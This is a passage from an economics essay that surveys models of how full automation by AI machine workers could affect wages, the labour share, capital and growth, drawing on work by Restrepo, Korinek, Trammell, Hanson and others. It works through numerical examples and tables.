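Automation could also slow itself down. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models an economy in which research can either automate existing tasks or create new ones that people do better than machines. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labour becomes cheaper relative to capital, which makes further automation less profitable and creating new tasks for people more profitable. The two kinds of research can balance, so that the economy grows steadily and workers keep a stable share of income.

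New work has appeared throughout the history of mechanisation. Trammell and Korinek cite research by David Autor and colleagues (2024) showing that new occupations have partly offset the work lost to machines. They warn that counting how many of today's tasks machines can do may make full automation look closer than it is, because the count omits the new and often harder tasks that keep appearing.

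Lower wages would discourage automation, but under full automation they would do so too late to protect living standards. In the dollar example, employers stop ordering machine workers when the human wage falls to $6,000, which keeps the wage from falling further but doesn't raise it. If a machine costs $600 a year instead, employers don't stop until people earn $600. Wages can then recover only through new tasks that machines cannot do as cheaply.

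Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the balance between automation and the creation of new tasks can fail. If capital is cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, their model ends with every task automated. Trammell and Korinek add that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities. Once machines have all of them, they can do any new task a person could do. New tasks might still appear, but employers would have no reason to give them to people unless customers cared who did the work.

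Ray and Mookherjee object to the assumption that new tasks favour people, asking why research couldn't equally well create tasks suited to robots. In their model, research can improve people, robots and equipment with equal ease, and the labour share still falls to zero, because as capital becomes plentiful, improving it is worth at least as much as improving labour. A permanent bias towards people would prevent this, but their model gives no economic reason to expect one. The case for a lasting balance is therefore weaker under full automation, when machines have every human ability that matters for production, than while they still lack some.

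### Work as training data

Work on new tasks might also produce the data that later lets machines take them over. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) starts from the fact that AI systems learn from records of work, such as a law firm's past cases or video of surgery. In its model, every unit of a task that anyone completes adds to the stock of data about that task. Machine productivity in the task is proportional to the stock of data raised to a power η (eta) between zero and one, while human productivity stays the same. If η is 0.5, four times as much data makes a machine twice as productive. Machines can therefore improve without a research breakthrough, because people produce the data by doing their jobs.

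The long-run outcome depends on how easily one task can replace another. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is no more than 1/η, which is 2 in this example, machines eventually do everything. Human wages first rise, because people work alongside more productive machines, and then level off. If the elasticity is higher, the economy can concentrate its capital on tasks that already have plenty of data and leave the others to people. Wages then grow without limit. However, machines still end up doing everything if data from each task helps with similar ones and a chain of such links connects the whole economy.

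Farboodi and colleagues model an economy in which the scarcity of work that machines cannot yet do raises wages at first but leads to stagnant wages later. They accept a common argument for optimism, but only for a given level of machine ability. According to this argument, when tasks are hard to replace with one another, the ones that machines cannot yet do become bottlenecks, and the people who do them should be well paid. But an economy that depends on bottleneck tasks also produces more of them, which generates the data to automate them.

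The last stages of automation are slow if the amount of capital is fixed. People's share of tasks shrinks as a power of time, so if it halved between year 10 and year 40, it might not halve again until year 160. If investors can add capital, growth accelerates without limit and output becomes infinite within a finite time, though wages still stagnate in the long run. No real economy could produce infinite output, but the result shows how strongly data and investment reinforce each other in the model.

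Some of the model's assumptions favour automation. It assumes that more data always makes machines more productive, with no upper limit in any task, and that every producer can use everyone's data for free. Real firms guard their data, which could keep people in some jobs for longer. Farboodi and colleagues also treat lower error rates in AI models as equivalent to higher economic productivity, which they call a substantial assumption.

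They suggest that people would have an early advantage in new tasks because they can learn from far fewer examples than current AI systems. That advantage would end once people's work had produced enough data for AI systems to learn the tasks. If new tasks appeared quickly, people could keep moving to the newest ones, for which there would be little data even from similar tasks. If they appeared slowly, AI systems could learn them from older, related work before people had much chance to do them. Acemoglu and Restrepo's balance would therefore depend on inventing new work faster than machines could learn it.

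## Wages when labour and capital can both be multiplied

If machines learn new tasks as quickly as people invent them, people have no lasting advantage in any kind of work. Even so, the human wage may end up where it started rather than collapse, if investors can multiply equipment as well as machine workers and nothing else is scarce. Land and energy complicate this result, so it helps to leave them out at first.

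### More workers, then more equipment

Korinek and Stiglitz assume that machine workers are perfect substitutes for people and that returns to scale are constant. Suppose

output = capital^(1/3) × (people + machine workers)^(2/3)

with 100 units of capital and 100 people. Output is 100, the wage is 0.67 and each unit of capital earns 0.33.

If one machine worker joins them, it earns about 0.66, roughly what it adds to output. Capital is now slightly scarcer relative to labour, so the wage falls by about 0.002. The 100 people lose 0.22 between them, and the owners of capital gain 0.22. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that capital owners gain exactly what existing workers lose whenever returns to scale are constant, because wages and capital income then add up to all of output. Since the new machine worker earns what it adds, any gain to capital must come from the existing workers.

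The table shows what happens when 100 machine workers arrive and capital later doubles.

| Stage | Capital | Machine workers | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Human labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Machine workers arrive | 100 | 100 | 159 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 33% |
| Capital catches up | 200 | 100 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33% |

In the second row, people have lost a fifth of their pay. The higher return on capital then encourages owners to build more equipment. When capital reaches 200, each worker has as much equipment as before and the wage is back at 0.67. People earn the same total as at the start, but that total is now a third of output instead of two thirds.

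Korinek and Stiglitz note that the owners of existing equipment did nothing to earn their temporary gain. A government could in principle tax that gain to compensate workers without discouraging investment, if it could tell old capital from new.

### How long the recovery takes

Wages might rise for a while if investors expected machine workers and built equipment for them in advance. But capital could also take decades to catch up. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) simulates an economy in which only the owners of capital save. In one scenario, robots are close but imperfect substitutes for people, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.5, and gradually become three times as productive.

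The high return on robots at first draws investment away from other equipment. The stock of that equipment shrinks by 4 per cent in five years and takes 14 years to recover. Wages stay below their old level for 20 years but eventually rise to 24 per cent above it. In other scenarios, the low-wage period lasts 50 years or more.

The easier it is to replace people with robots, the further and longer wages fall, but the more they eventually gain. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, however, wages never recover and settle 13.4 per cent below where they began.

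Korinek and Stiglitz's example ends better for workers because the return on capital goes back to its old level. In Berg and colleagues' simulation, robots become cheaper relative to other equipment, and the return on capital stays permanently higher. Firms therefore give each worker less equipment than before, however much capital they accumulate. Cheaper machine workers lower wages in the same way in Trammell and Korinek's model of endogenous automation.

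### Why cheap machine work need not mean low wages

The effect on wages depends on returns to scale as well as on how closely machines can replace people. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), Trammell works through the combinations for a case where capital becomes very plentiful and people themselves become no more productive.

| Returns to scale | Machines are imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
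|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Wages may rise or fall |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

An example of imperfect substitution with constant returns is

output = (√capital + √people)²

Machines could produce everything in this example without people, yet the wage still rises as capital grows. With 100 people and 100 units of capital, the wage is 2. If capital grows to 10,000 units, the wage rises to 11, although people's share of income falls from 50 to 9 per cent. The wage rises because capital is so plentiful that even a slight advantage from combining it with human work is worth a lot.

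If capital and labour are perfect substitutes and returns are constant, output might be capital plus people. The wage is then 1 however much capital there is. If output is instead the square root of that sum, returns are decreasing, and enough growth in capital to raise the sum about fiftyfold cuts the wage to about a seventh of its former level. If output is the square of the sum, returns are increasing, and the same growth raises the wage about fiftyfold. Returns might increase like this if a larger economy allowed much more specialisation.

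With perfect substitution and constant returns, wages could rise or fall, because full automation may change the level at which they settle. In the earlier example where a machine worker took 100 units of capital, the wage settled at 9.8. That would be a rise for people who had been working with 25 units of equipment each, but a fall for people who had 100.

Trammell uses these cases to answer the common question of why anyone would hire a person at a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If returns are constant, a kilowatt-hour that can do so much work is valuable, so the owners of power plants can charge more for it. The robot looks cheap only if electricity is priced as it was before robots could do this work.

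The question also depends on treating the whole economy like a single industry. If robots took over taxi driving and nothing else, there would be many more rides, fares would fall and drivers would earn less. But if every industry had twice as many workers and twice as much equipment, taxi passengers would also have twice as much to offer for a ride, so fares need not fall relative to other prices.

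This answer is only partly reassuring. If machines could build power plants cheaply, competition would bring the price of electricity back down. Investment would then shift from equipment to machine workers that needed very little capital, and wages would fall. So the relevant comparison is between the cost of a machine worker and the cost of the equipment that workers use, and comparing the machine's cost with today's salaries can mislead.

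Trammell considers constant returns to scale a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's. Natural resources receive a small share of income, and opening trade between similar countries does not raise output much, so neither crowding nor size seems to matter greatly.

### The comparison with immigration

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages should fall at first and recover once investment has equipped the newcomers.

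Immigration to Israel was unusually large between the end of 1989 and 1997, when more than 710,000 Russian Jews arrived and increased the working-age population by 15 per cent. Cohen and Hsieh, in *Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel*, found that native Israelis' average wages fell and the return to capital rose during the height of the influx in 1990 and 1991. An investment boom followed, and by 1997 both had returned to their earlier levels.

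Eckstein and Weiss adjust for the quality of the immigrants' labour and find that capital per worker hardly changed and native wages were stable. The two accounts differ on whether wages dipped, but neither reports lasting harm.

Estimated effects in the United States are also small. Ottaviano and Peri, in *Immigration and National Wages*, calculate that immigration between 1990 and 2006 lowered average native wages by 0.4 per cent in the short run and raised them by 0.6 per cent in the long run. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* says wages may recover quickly if firms anticipate immigration and invest early.

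With increasing returns, multiplying labour and capital could leave wages higher than before. In *Immigration, Investment, and Real Wages*, Brezis and Krugman (1996) model a country where a larger workforce makes it worthwhile to produce a wider range of specialised parts and services. Immigration first lowers wages by making capital scarce. Investment then rises until there is more capital per worker than at the start, and wages rise above their original level.

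But the model assumes that the country can borrow as much as it likes from abroad at a fixed interest rate. That may be roughly true of Israel, but the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from. If every country built machine workers at once, they would all compete for the same savings.

Machine workers would also keep arriving. Trott (2011), in *A Capital Mistake?*, notes that capital can catch up after a single wave of immigration but stays behind if the workforce permanently grows faster. In Trott's calculation, immigration adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to American workforce growth and keeps average wages about 5 per cent lower than they would otherwise be. By the same formula, machine workers that added 10 percentage points a year would keep wages about 39 per cent lower if people saved the same fraction of their income.

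That figure is probably too pessimistic for machines, because investors can choose between building machine workers and building equipment, whereas immigrants do not time their arrival to suit the supply of equipment. If equipment became very scarce, it would earn more than machine workers and investors would build it instead.

### How some workers lose while total wages rise

Immigrants often have different skills from natives. Trammell and Korinek explain that, under constant returns to scale, immigration must then raise natives' total pay once capital has adjusted, although natives whose skills are most like the immigrants' may earn less.

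Suppose an economy needs carers and drivers in a fixed pattern:

output = √(carers × drivers)

With 100 drivers and 100 carers, output is 100 and everyone earns 0.5. Adding 300 machine workers that can drive but not care for people doubles output to 200. Carers then earn 1 each, while drivers, human or machine, earn 0.25. People's total pay rises from 100 to 125, although the human drivers' pay halves.

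The total rises because each machine driver adds less to output than the one before. The first adds about 0.5 and the last about 0.25, but because of competition they all earn 0.25. The difference between what they add and what they earn goes to people, and in this case the carers gain more than the whole difference.

If the human drivers could retrain as carers at no cost, they would all do so. The 200 carers would then earn 0.61 each, and everyone would be better off than before the machines came. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) proves a more general version of this result, in which all workers gain from new technology if they can move freely between occupations. When they can't, a government could still tax the winners to compensate the losers, although Caselli and Manning acknowledge that this may be politically difficult.

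Immigration also appears to hurt close substitutes most. Ottaviano and Peri estimate that new immigrants lowered the wages of earlier immigrants by about 6 per cent, far more than they affected natives. The split is wider when Berg and colleagues simulate robots that replace only low-skilled workers. Skilled wages rise by 56 to 157 per cent in the long run and low-skilled wages fall by 26 to 56 per cent.

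Full automation would not necessarily end such differences. In one of Trammell's examples, machines can produce everything, but one group's work still combines slightly better with capital than machine labour does. That group's wages rise as capital grows. Machines perfectly replace the other group's work, and full automation may lower that group's wages. If nearly everyone belongs to the second group, most people's wages could fall even as the total wage bill rises.

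### When capital leaves the tools that people use

Caselli and Manning also prove that new technology raises the average wage if returns are constant, markets are competitive, the interest rate stays the same, and capital goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Labour is then the only input in limited supply, so workers as a group receive the gains, although some may lose.

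Full automation could break the condition that interest rates do not rise. If they rise, owners of capital take part of the gain and may take more than all of it, leaving workers worse off. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why technology should raise interest rates, but they compare economies that have stopped growing, and they note that interest rates depend on growth in most standard models. Machine workers that could build more machine workers would make growth much faster. Their result is therefore better evidence about ordinary new technology than about full automation.

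Trammell and Korinek show how wages can fall in such an economy, even without any shortage of land. They suppose that there are two ways to produce the same goods. Robots can work entirely on their own, or people can work with equipment:

output = A × robot capital + equipment^α × (B × people)^(1 − α)

Here A is the output of a unit of robot capital, B is the productivity of human work, and α is the share of income that goes to equipment in the human part of the economy. Owners can use their capital either way, so they move it until both uses earn the same. A unit of robot capital earns A, and a unit of equipment earns α × (B × people ÷ equipment)^(1 − α). Setting the two equal gives

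equipment = B × people × (α/A)^(1/(1 − α))

Better robots therefore leave people with less equipment. The wage is (1 − α) × B × (equipment ÷ (B × people))^α, and substituting the amount of equipment gives

wage = (1 − α) × B × (α/A)^(α/(1 − α))

The table uses the earlier economy of 100 people and 100 units of capital, with α = 1/3 and B = 1. Robots become worth using once A reaches 0.33, the return that equipment already earns.

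| A | Equipment people use | Robot capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 35 | 65 | 114 | 0.47 |
| 1.33 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 167 | 0.33 |

When robots become four times as productive, people keep only an eighth of their equipment and half of their wage. More saving would not raise the wage. If total capital doubled to 200, owners would put all of the extra into robots, because more equipment would earn less than the 1.33 that robots earn. These robots don't use the equipment that people use, whereas Korinek and Stiglitz's machine workers do, which gives anyone who wants to employ more of those workers a reason to build more equipment.

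Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress labour-depleting, because its effect on wages is like that of making people less productive. It follows from the wage formula that wages rise only if

growth of B > α/(1 − α) × growth of A

When α is one third, the fraction on the right is one half, so if robots improve by 20 per cent a year, the productivity of human work must grow by about 10 per cent a year to keep wages steady. If α were one half, human productivity would have to grow as fast as robot productivity.

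If robots improved by 20 per cent a year, labour productivity (B) would have to grow by 10 per cent a year to keep wages from falling, which would be very fast by historical standards. Trammell and Korinek put labour productivity growth in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution at about 2 per cent a year, enough to offset robot improvements of about 4 per cent. If B kept growing at 2 per cent while robots improved by 20 per cent, wages would halve in about a decade.

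Better AI could also improve the tools that people use, which would raise B. But firms may have little reason to focus on those tools. Trammell and Korinek, like Ray and Mookherjee, find that once capital is plentiful, improving it is at least as profitable as improving people's tools, if it is no harder to do. Replying to comments on the essay about wages, Trammell took no position on how likely wages were to fall but considered the movement of capital away from people's tools an important reason for pessimism.

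The model sets no lower limit on wages. They could fall below subsistence even while output grew faster and faster and robots always earned more than their upkeep.

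## Wages set by the computing cost of replacing a worker

Wages would have a lower limit if computing power stayed scarce. When every computer already has valuable work to do, using one to replace a person means giving up some of that work. In the long run of the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025), people therefore earn the value of the computing power that their work saves. Their wages don't collapse as computers become more plentiful, but they stop keeping up with economic growth.

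### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Output in Restrepo's model depends on many kinds of work, such as growing food, delivering goods and treating patients. People and computers can both do this work, though some kinds take a computer far more operations than others.

Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of computing will eventually be enough to do any kind of work. For physical jobs, the energy that machines use counts as part of the computing. Restrepo applies the assumption even to therapy, arguing that few people would insist on a human therapist if a machine knew them perfectly, was always available and never got tired. Restrepo also assumes that the total amount of computing grows without limit. Even so, some work may take so much computing that it makes more sense to leave it to people.

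Whether machines must take over a kind of work depends on whether it is a bottleneck. Restrepo defines bottleneck work as work whose amount must grow without limit for output to do so, unless an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed, without its price rising excessively, while the rest of the economy keeps growing. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples of supplementary work.

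In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that computing could hardly replace athletes, because people watch sport to see other people struggle and succeed. They add that this may not matter much, since the economy could grow without limit as long as machines did enough of the other work. Restrepo's slides for *We Won't Be Missed* also describe sport and art as unlikely bottlenecks to growth.

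### How people and machines divide the work

A small economy with two bottlenecks shows how the model works. Suppose

output = √(planning × repairs)

and each of 100 people can do one unit of either kind of work. A machine needs 1 unit of computing to do a unit of planning and 4 to do a unit of repairs.

| Computing | Who does the work | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do everything | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
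| 100 | Machines plan, people repair | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 400 | Machines plan, people repair | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3,600 | Machines plan and do 80% of repairs | 1,000 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 39,600 | Machines plan and do 98% of repairs | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1% |

Machines start with planning, where each unit of computing does four times as much work as it would in repairs. By the time there are 100 units of computing, all the workers have moved to repairs. The amount of planning then grows while the number of repairs stays at 100, so repairs become more valuable and the wage doubles.

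Above 400 units of computing, owners gain by using machines for repairs as well as planning. If machines still did only planning with 3,600 units, output would be 600. One more repair would add about 3 to output, while the 4 units of computing it required would add only about 0.33 if used for planning. Owners would therefore move computing into repairs, raising output to 1,000.

Restrepo proves that the same thing happens with any number of bottlenecks. If people alone did some essential kind of work, its supply would stay limited while everything else grew. Its value would rise until it exceeded the cost of the computing needed to do it. So machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may keep working alongside them.

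### Why computing and labour add up

Once machines do both kinds of work, a person who makes one repair frees 4 units of computing for something else. The 100 people are therefore worth 400 extra units of computing, and

output = 0.25 × (computing + 400)

The 0.25 is the output each unit of computing adds, so a person who saves 4 units earns 1. Before this point, more computing made human work more valuable because the two complemented each other in production. Now their contributions to output just add together, so further computing does not raise the wage.

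In the general version, people with several skills do whichever work would take a machine the most computing, since this saves the most. Each kind of worker who competes with machines earns a wage equal to what the computing they save could produce. Total wages then stay constant while output grows as fast as computing, so the labour share falls towards zero.

People who do supplementary work that machines never take over earn less than the cost of the computing that could replace them. If they earned more, employers would switch to machines. The headline of *Fortune*'s article about Restrepo's paper, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026), goes further than the paper. Restrepo says only that most jobs might not be automated, and a job that survives because it isn't worth automating may not be well paid.

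Wages can still rise if technology improves. Restrepo also considers an economy in which machines do research and ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Suppose each doubling of technology requires eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. If computing grows by 30 per cent a year, technology grows by about 10 per cent and output by about 40 per cent. Wages also grow by 10 per cent, because better technology raises the output from each unit of computing, but the labour share still falls towards zero.

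### Which wages are higher than before

Restrepo also concludes that average wages end up at least as high as before AI. He imagines a group of workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole population, moving to a zone without AI. With constant returns to scale, they could produce as much per person as people did before AI. If their average wage in the AI economy were lower than that, moving them would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximize output, so the average wage can't be lower.

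The comparison is with an economy that has no computing, not today's economy. It also concerns the average wage, so some workers could lose a great deal. The zone works only if computing and skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land, the people in the zone may have to outbid the owners of machines for it. Restrepo acknowledges this limit but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, wages and land rents combined would still rise, which helps people who own land.

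Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. In the two-task economy, both sides can be right. Suppose computing reaches 3,600 units before engineers work out how to automate repairs. People earn 3 each, because repairs are essential and only people can do them. Once machines can do repairs too, output jumps from 600 to 1,000. The wage falls by two thirds, to 1, which is still twice what people earned before there were any machines.

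Restrepo's own analysis includes such falls. If computing is plentiful and better algorithms arrive one at a time, each group of workers takes a sudden pay cut when machines learn the last task that only that group could do. If engineers have the algorithms but computing is scarce, machines take over gradually and total wages rise throughout, as in the table. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, because some tasks need better algorithms before machines can take them over and others need cheaper computing. They also warn that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what they add to output, which would undermine the calculation.

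### How much computing would match everyone

Restrepo uses estimates of the brain's computing power to show how small the labour share could become. The estimates range from about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one person, or 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁷ for 8 billion people. Restrepo puts the capacity of all computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, which would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8 million-fold, or double 13 to 23 times, to match all human brains. If the formula applied by then, people would still receive up to half of all income. Six or seven more doublings would bring their share down to 1 per cent.

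The figure for computers is out of date. Restrepo's source, AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), gives about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second for the graphics and AI chips in use in early 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100, so those chips total about 4 × 10²². That would match the brains of 40 million people on the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power and 40,000 on the highest. Matching everyone's brains would take another 8 to 18 doublings of computing capacity.

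These totals are not directly comparable. AI Impacts included ordinary graphics cards and counted calculations at higher precision, which chips perform more slowly. Epoch counted only specialised AI chips from the largest designers, and about a fifth of those were probably not yet running. Both used maximum speeds, which chips rarely reach.

A larger problem is that the brain's speed may be a poor guide to the cost of replacing a worker. A computer can do a payroll with a tiny fraction of the operations an accountant's brain uses, but it might need far more operations than a plumber's brain to fix a leak. Better algorithms could also reduce the computing needed for either job. We therefore can't use the brain estimates to predict when wages would level off, but they suggest that the labour share could eventually become tiny if computing keeps growing.

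### Scarce materials and costly computing

Wages in Restrepo's model hold steady because returns to scale are constant and there is no fixed factor, so each unit of computing adds as much as the last. Cheaper chips lead to more computing, but they don't reduce the value of the computing that a person saves. In Hanson's model, by contrast, wages fall with the price of computers. Restrepo's model also leaves out the equipment that people work with, so machines can't draw capital away from that equipment as they do in Trammell and Korinek's model.

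Thompson and colleagues question the assumption of constant returns. Rare earth minerals, for example, could limit growth no matter how capable AI became. Restrepo's results hold only if machines can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. If they can't, wages fall as computing grows, which also happens in Trammell's case of perfect substitutes with decreasing returns.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing will keep growing as easily as Restrepo assumes. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48 per cent between 1994 and 2004 to 8 per cent between 2008 and 2013. But Epoch AI reports that AI chips have since become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, and that total AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

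Much of that growth comes from higher spending. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. If computing kept tripling every year, it would match the estimated computing power of 8 billion human brains in about 5 to 11 years. At 30 per cent growth a year, roughly what better chips would provide without higher spending, it would take 20 to 47 years. Epoch expects the largest AI companies to keep up their recent growth in computing only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Restrepo's assumption that computing keeps growing is therefore more likely to hold over decades than over the next few years.

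Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of computing. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in computing, while more efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold increase. They caution that algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits.

One of their examples is out of date. They noted that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, was only 16 per cent in August 2025, while people averaged 62 per cent. In February 2026 Google reported that its Gemini 3 Deep Think system had scored 84.6 per cent, so the test is no longer a good example of a task that would need vastly more computing before machines could match people.

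Their argument that capable machines may remain too expensive has held up better. They cite a computer vision study that found people would remain cheaper than machines for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that the cost of AI systems rises extremely fast with their capability. But the paper takes wages as given, so it can't show how they would change if machines became cheap enough to use everywhere.

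*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a different bottleneck. Its model assumes that people must check the work of AI agents, and that unchecked work can look useful while harming the economy. If people alone could do this checking, their pay could keep rising with output. This is an objection to Restrepo's first assumption, because machines that can do all work can also do the checking.

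### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues more optimistically that because computing is scarce, people could still have plenty of work even if machines were better than them at everything. The argument relies on comparative advantage, which a worker has in the job that requires giving up the least of anything else. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary will still hire one, because typing would take time away from making deals.

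In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing can produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so it makes sense to use it for engineering and leave the medical work to the human doctor.

The doctor's pay also has a limit in this example. A fifth of the computing could do the doctor's hour of medical work, and that fifth would earn $400 doing engineering. If the doctor charged more than $400, patients could outbid the engineering firm for the computing. The doctor keeps the job only by charging less than that, as Restrepo's supplementary workers do.

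Smith argues that comparative advantage would still matter however abundant and cheap computing became, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. This holds for the total value of computing, but not necessarily for the value of each unit. In the two-task economy, increasing computing from 3,600 to 39,600 units raises output tenfold, yet each unit still adds 0.25 and the wage stays at 1. For wages to keep rising, better technology would have to make each unit of computing more productive.

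Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that any kind of work will be done only by people. In an example from Restrepo's slides, machines make bread and people make wine. As computing grows, bread becomes abundant while wine stays scarce, so it makes sense for machines to make both. The principle comes from David Ricardo, who showed only that at least one of two trading countries will specialise. A large country may produce both goods and set their relative price, while a small one makes only what it is relatively good at. In the two-task economy, people still do only repairs, even when machines do most of the repairs.

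Machines may even take over work in which people have a comparative advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models jobs as sequences of steps. If AI does the steps before and after one that suits a person better, letting AI do all three can cost less than handing the work to the person and back. In the model, this can be true however large the person's advantage in the middle step is, depending on the costs of the neighbouring steps.

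Even when comparative advantage decides who does what, wages can fall. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker with the same abilities as an AI saves a firm the cost of one machine, and a person who is good at coordinating others can earn more than an AI that is better at everything else. In one example, ten people are good at production for every one who is good at coordination. As AI improves, the coordinators move from human teams to AI teams and keep their jobs, while the production workers leave employment. Wages fall for both groups along the way.

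Barnett makes the more basic objection that comparative advantage does not guarantee that people can live on what they earn. It shows only that people and machines can both gain by trading, compared with not trading. Anyone can find work at a low enough wage, but that wage may not buy enough food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly points out that no economic law ensures there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that jobs will pay above any particular level.

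The gain from trade does amount to a living wage if people can support themselves without machines. Restrepo's zone without AI relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness, since people need land and energy to live there. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed in a new introduction that the argument depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people. A chip shortage would be such a limit, because people don't need chips to work.

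Smith cites the cost of chip factories, which has roughly doubled every four years, as evidence that chips will stay scarce. But a factory's cost is a poor measure of scarcity when each new generation of chips does more for the same money. If chips become easy to make, energy and land could become the main limits on AI, and people need both. Smith accepts that the owners of AI could then bid up energy prices until people could not afford food, and therefore favours laws that limit how much energy and land data centres can use.

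## Wages when land and energy are fixed

Investors can give each new machine worker as much equipment as the last, but they can't create more land for it. Computers need both a site and power. If land or energy is fixed, each new worker leaves less of it for the others, and wages may no longer hold steady as they can under constant returns. Malthus described the same problem, but with births adding the workers instead of investment in machines.

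Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that in such an economy the scarce resource eventually limits growth, human wages fall, and the owners of the resource take all the gains. How far wages fall depends on how heavily production relies on the resource, and can range from a modest pay cut to a wage that nobody could live on.

### Machine workers and decreasing returns

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, added machine workers to a standard growth model and found that growth could become ten times faster or more while wages fell as quickly as computer prices. In the 2001 version of the paper, Hanson assumes that

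output = A × labour^0.25 × capital^0.5 × computers^0.02

Labour includes people and machine workers, while "computers" are ordinary computers that help people do their jobs. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only 71 per cent. Hanson chose decreasing returns to keep growth from accelerating without limit. He doesn't attribute them to land, but a fixed factor that earned the other 23 per cent of income would have the same effect.

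The human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology (A) improves by 1 per cent, and the price of computers halves every two years. At first a machine worker costs far more than a person, so nobody builds one, and wages rise with output per person. Eventually computers become cheap enough for investors to start building machine workers, and from then on

wage = price of a machine worker × (interest rate + yearly fall in price)

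This is the yearly cost of a machine worker, as in the earlier dollar example, but without wear or running costs. If the interest rate is steady, the wage halves every two years along with the price of computers. After ten years it is about 3 per cent of its starting level.

Output grows much faster than before. The growth rates below are continuous, like interest that compounds at every moment, so a price that halves every two years falls at 34.7 per cent a year. In steady growth, capital grows as fast as output. The number of computers grows faster still, by the growth of output plus 34.7, because the same spending buys more of them each year. Multiplying the growth of each input by its exponent gives, before there are any machine workers,

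growth = 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.5 × growth + 0.02 × (growth + 34.7)

The solution is 4.3 per cent a year, which doubles output every 16 years. Once investors build machine workers, labour grows as fast as the number of computers instead of at 1.5 per cent:

growth = 1 + 0.25 × (growth + 34.7) + 0.5 × growth + 0.02 × (growth + 34.7)

The solution is now growth of 45 per cent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, so output per worker falls despite the boom. Two of the three Malthusian outcomes occur together, since human wages collapse and machine workers earn only what they cost, but the economy grows faster than ever.

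Most of the extra growth comes from cheaper computers. If their price stopped falling, an economy with machine workers would grow by only 4.3 per cent a year. At the 30 per cent yearly improvement in cost-effectiveness that Epoch AI reports for recent AI chips, it would grow by about 35 per cent a year. With Hanson's numbers, the interest rate would also have to be at least 33 per cent, or investment would exceed total output. A jump in interest rates would raise the cost of machine workers, which would delay the fall in wages but not prevent it.

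The result is also sensitive to returns to scale. When Hanson raises all three exponents by a fifth, which leaves only about 8 per cent for a fixed factor, output doubles in less than six months. In a version where technology improves with experience, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months when machines take over only about 4 per cent of human work, and if they take over slightly more, growth accelerates without limit.

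Hanson defended such growth rates by citing a projection, based on long-run history, that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. The projection came with a warning that it was very uncertain, and the acceleration had not happened by late 2026. The model is more useful for showing how wages and growth could move in opposite directions than for predicting when they will.

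### Jobs that people keep

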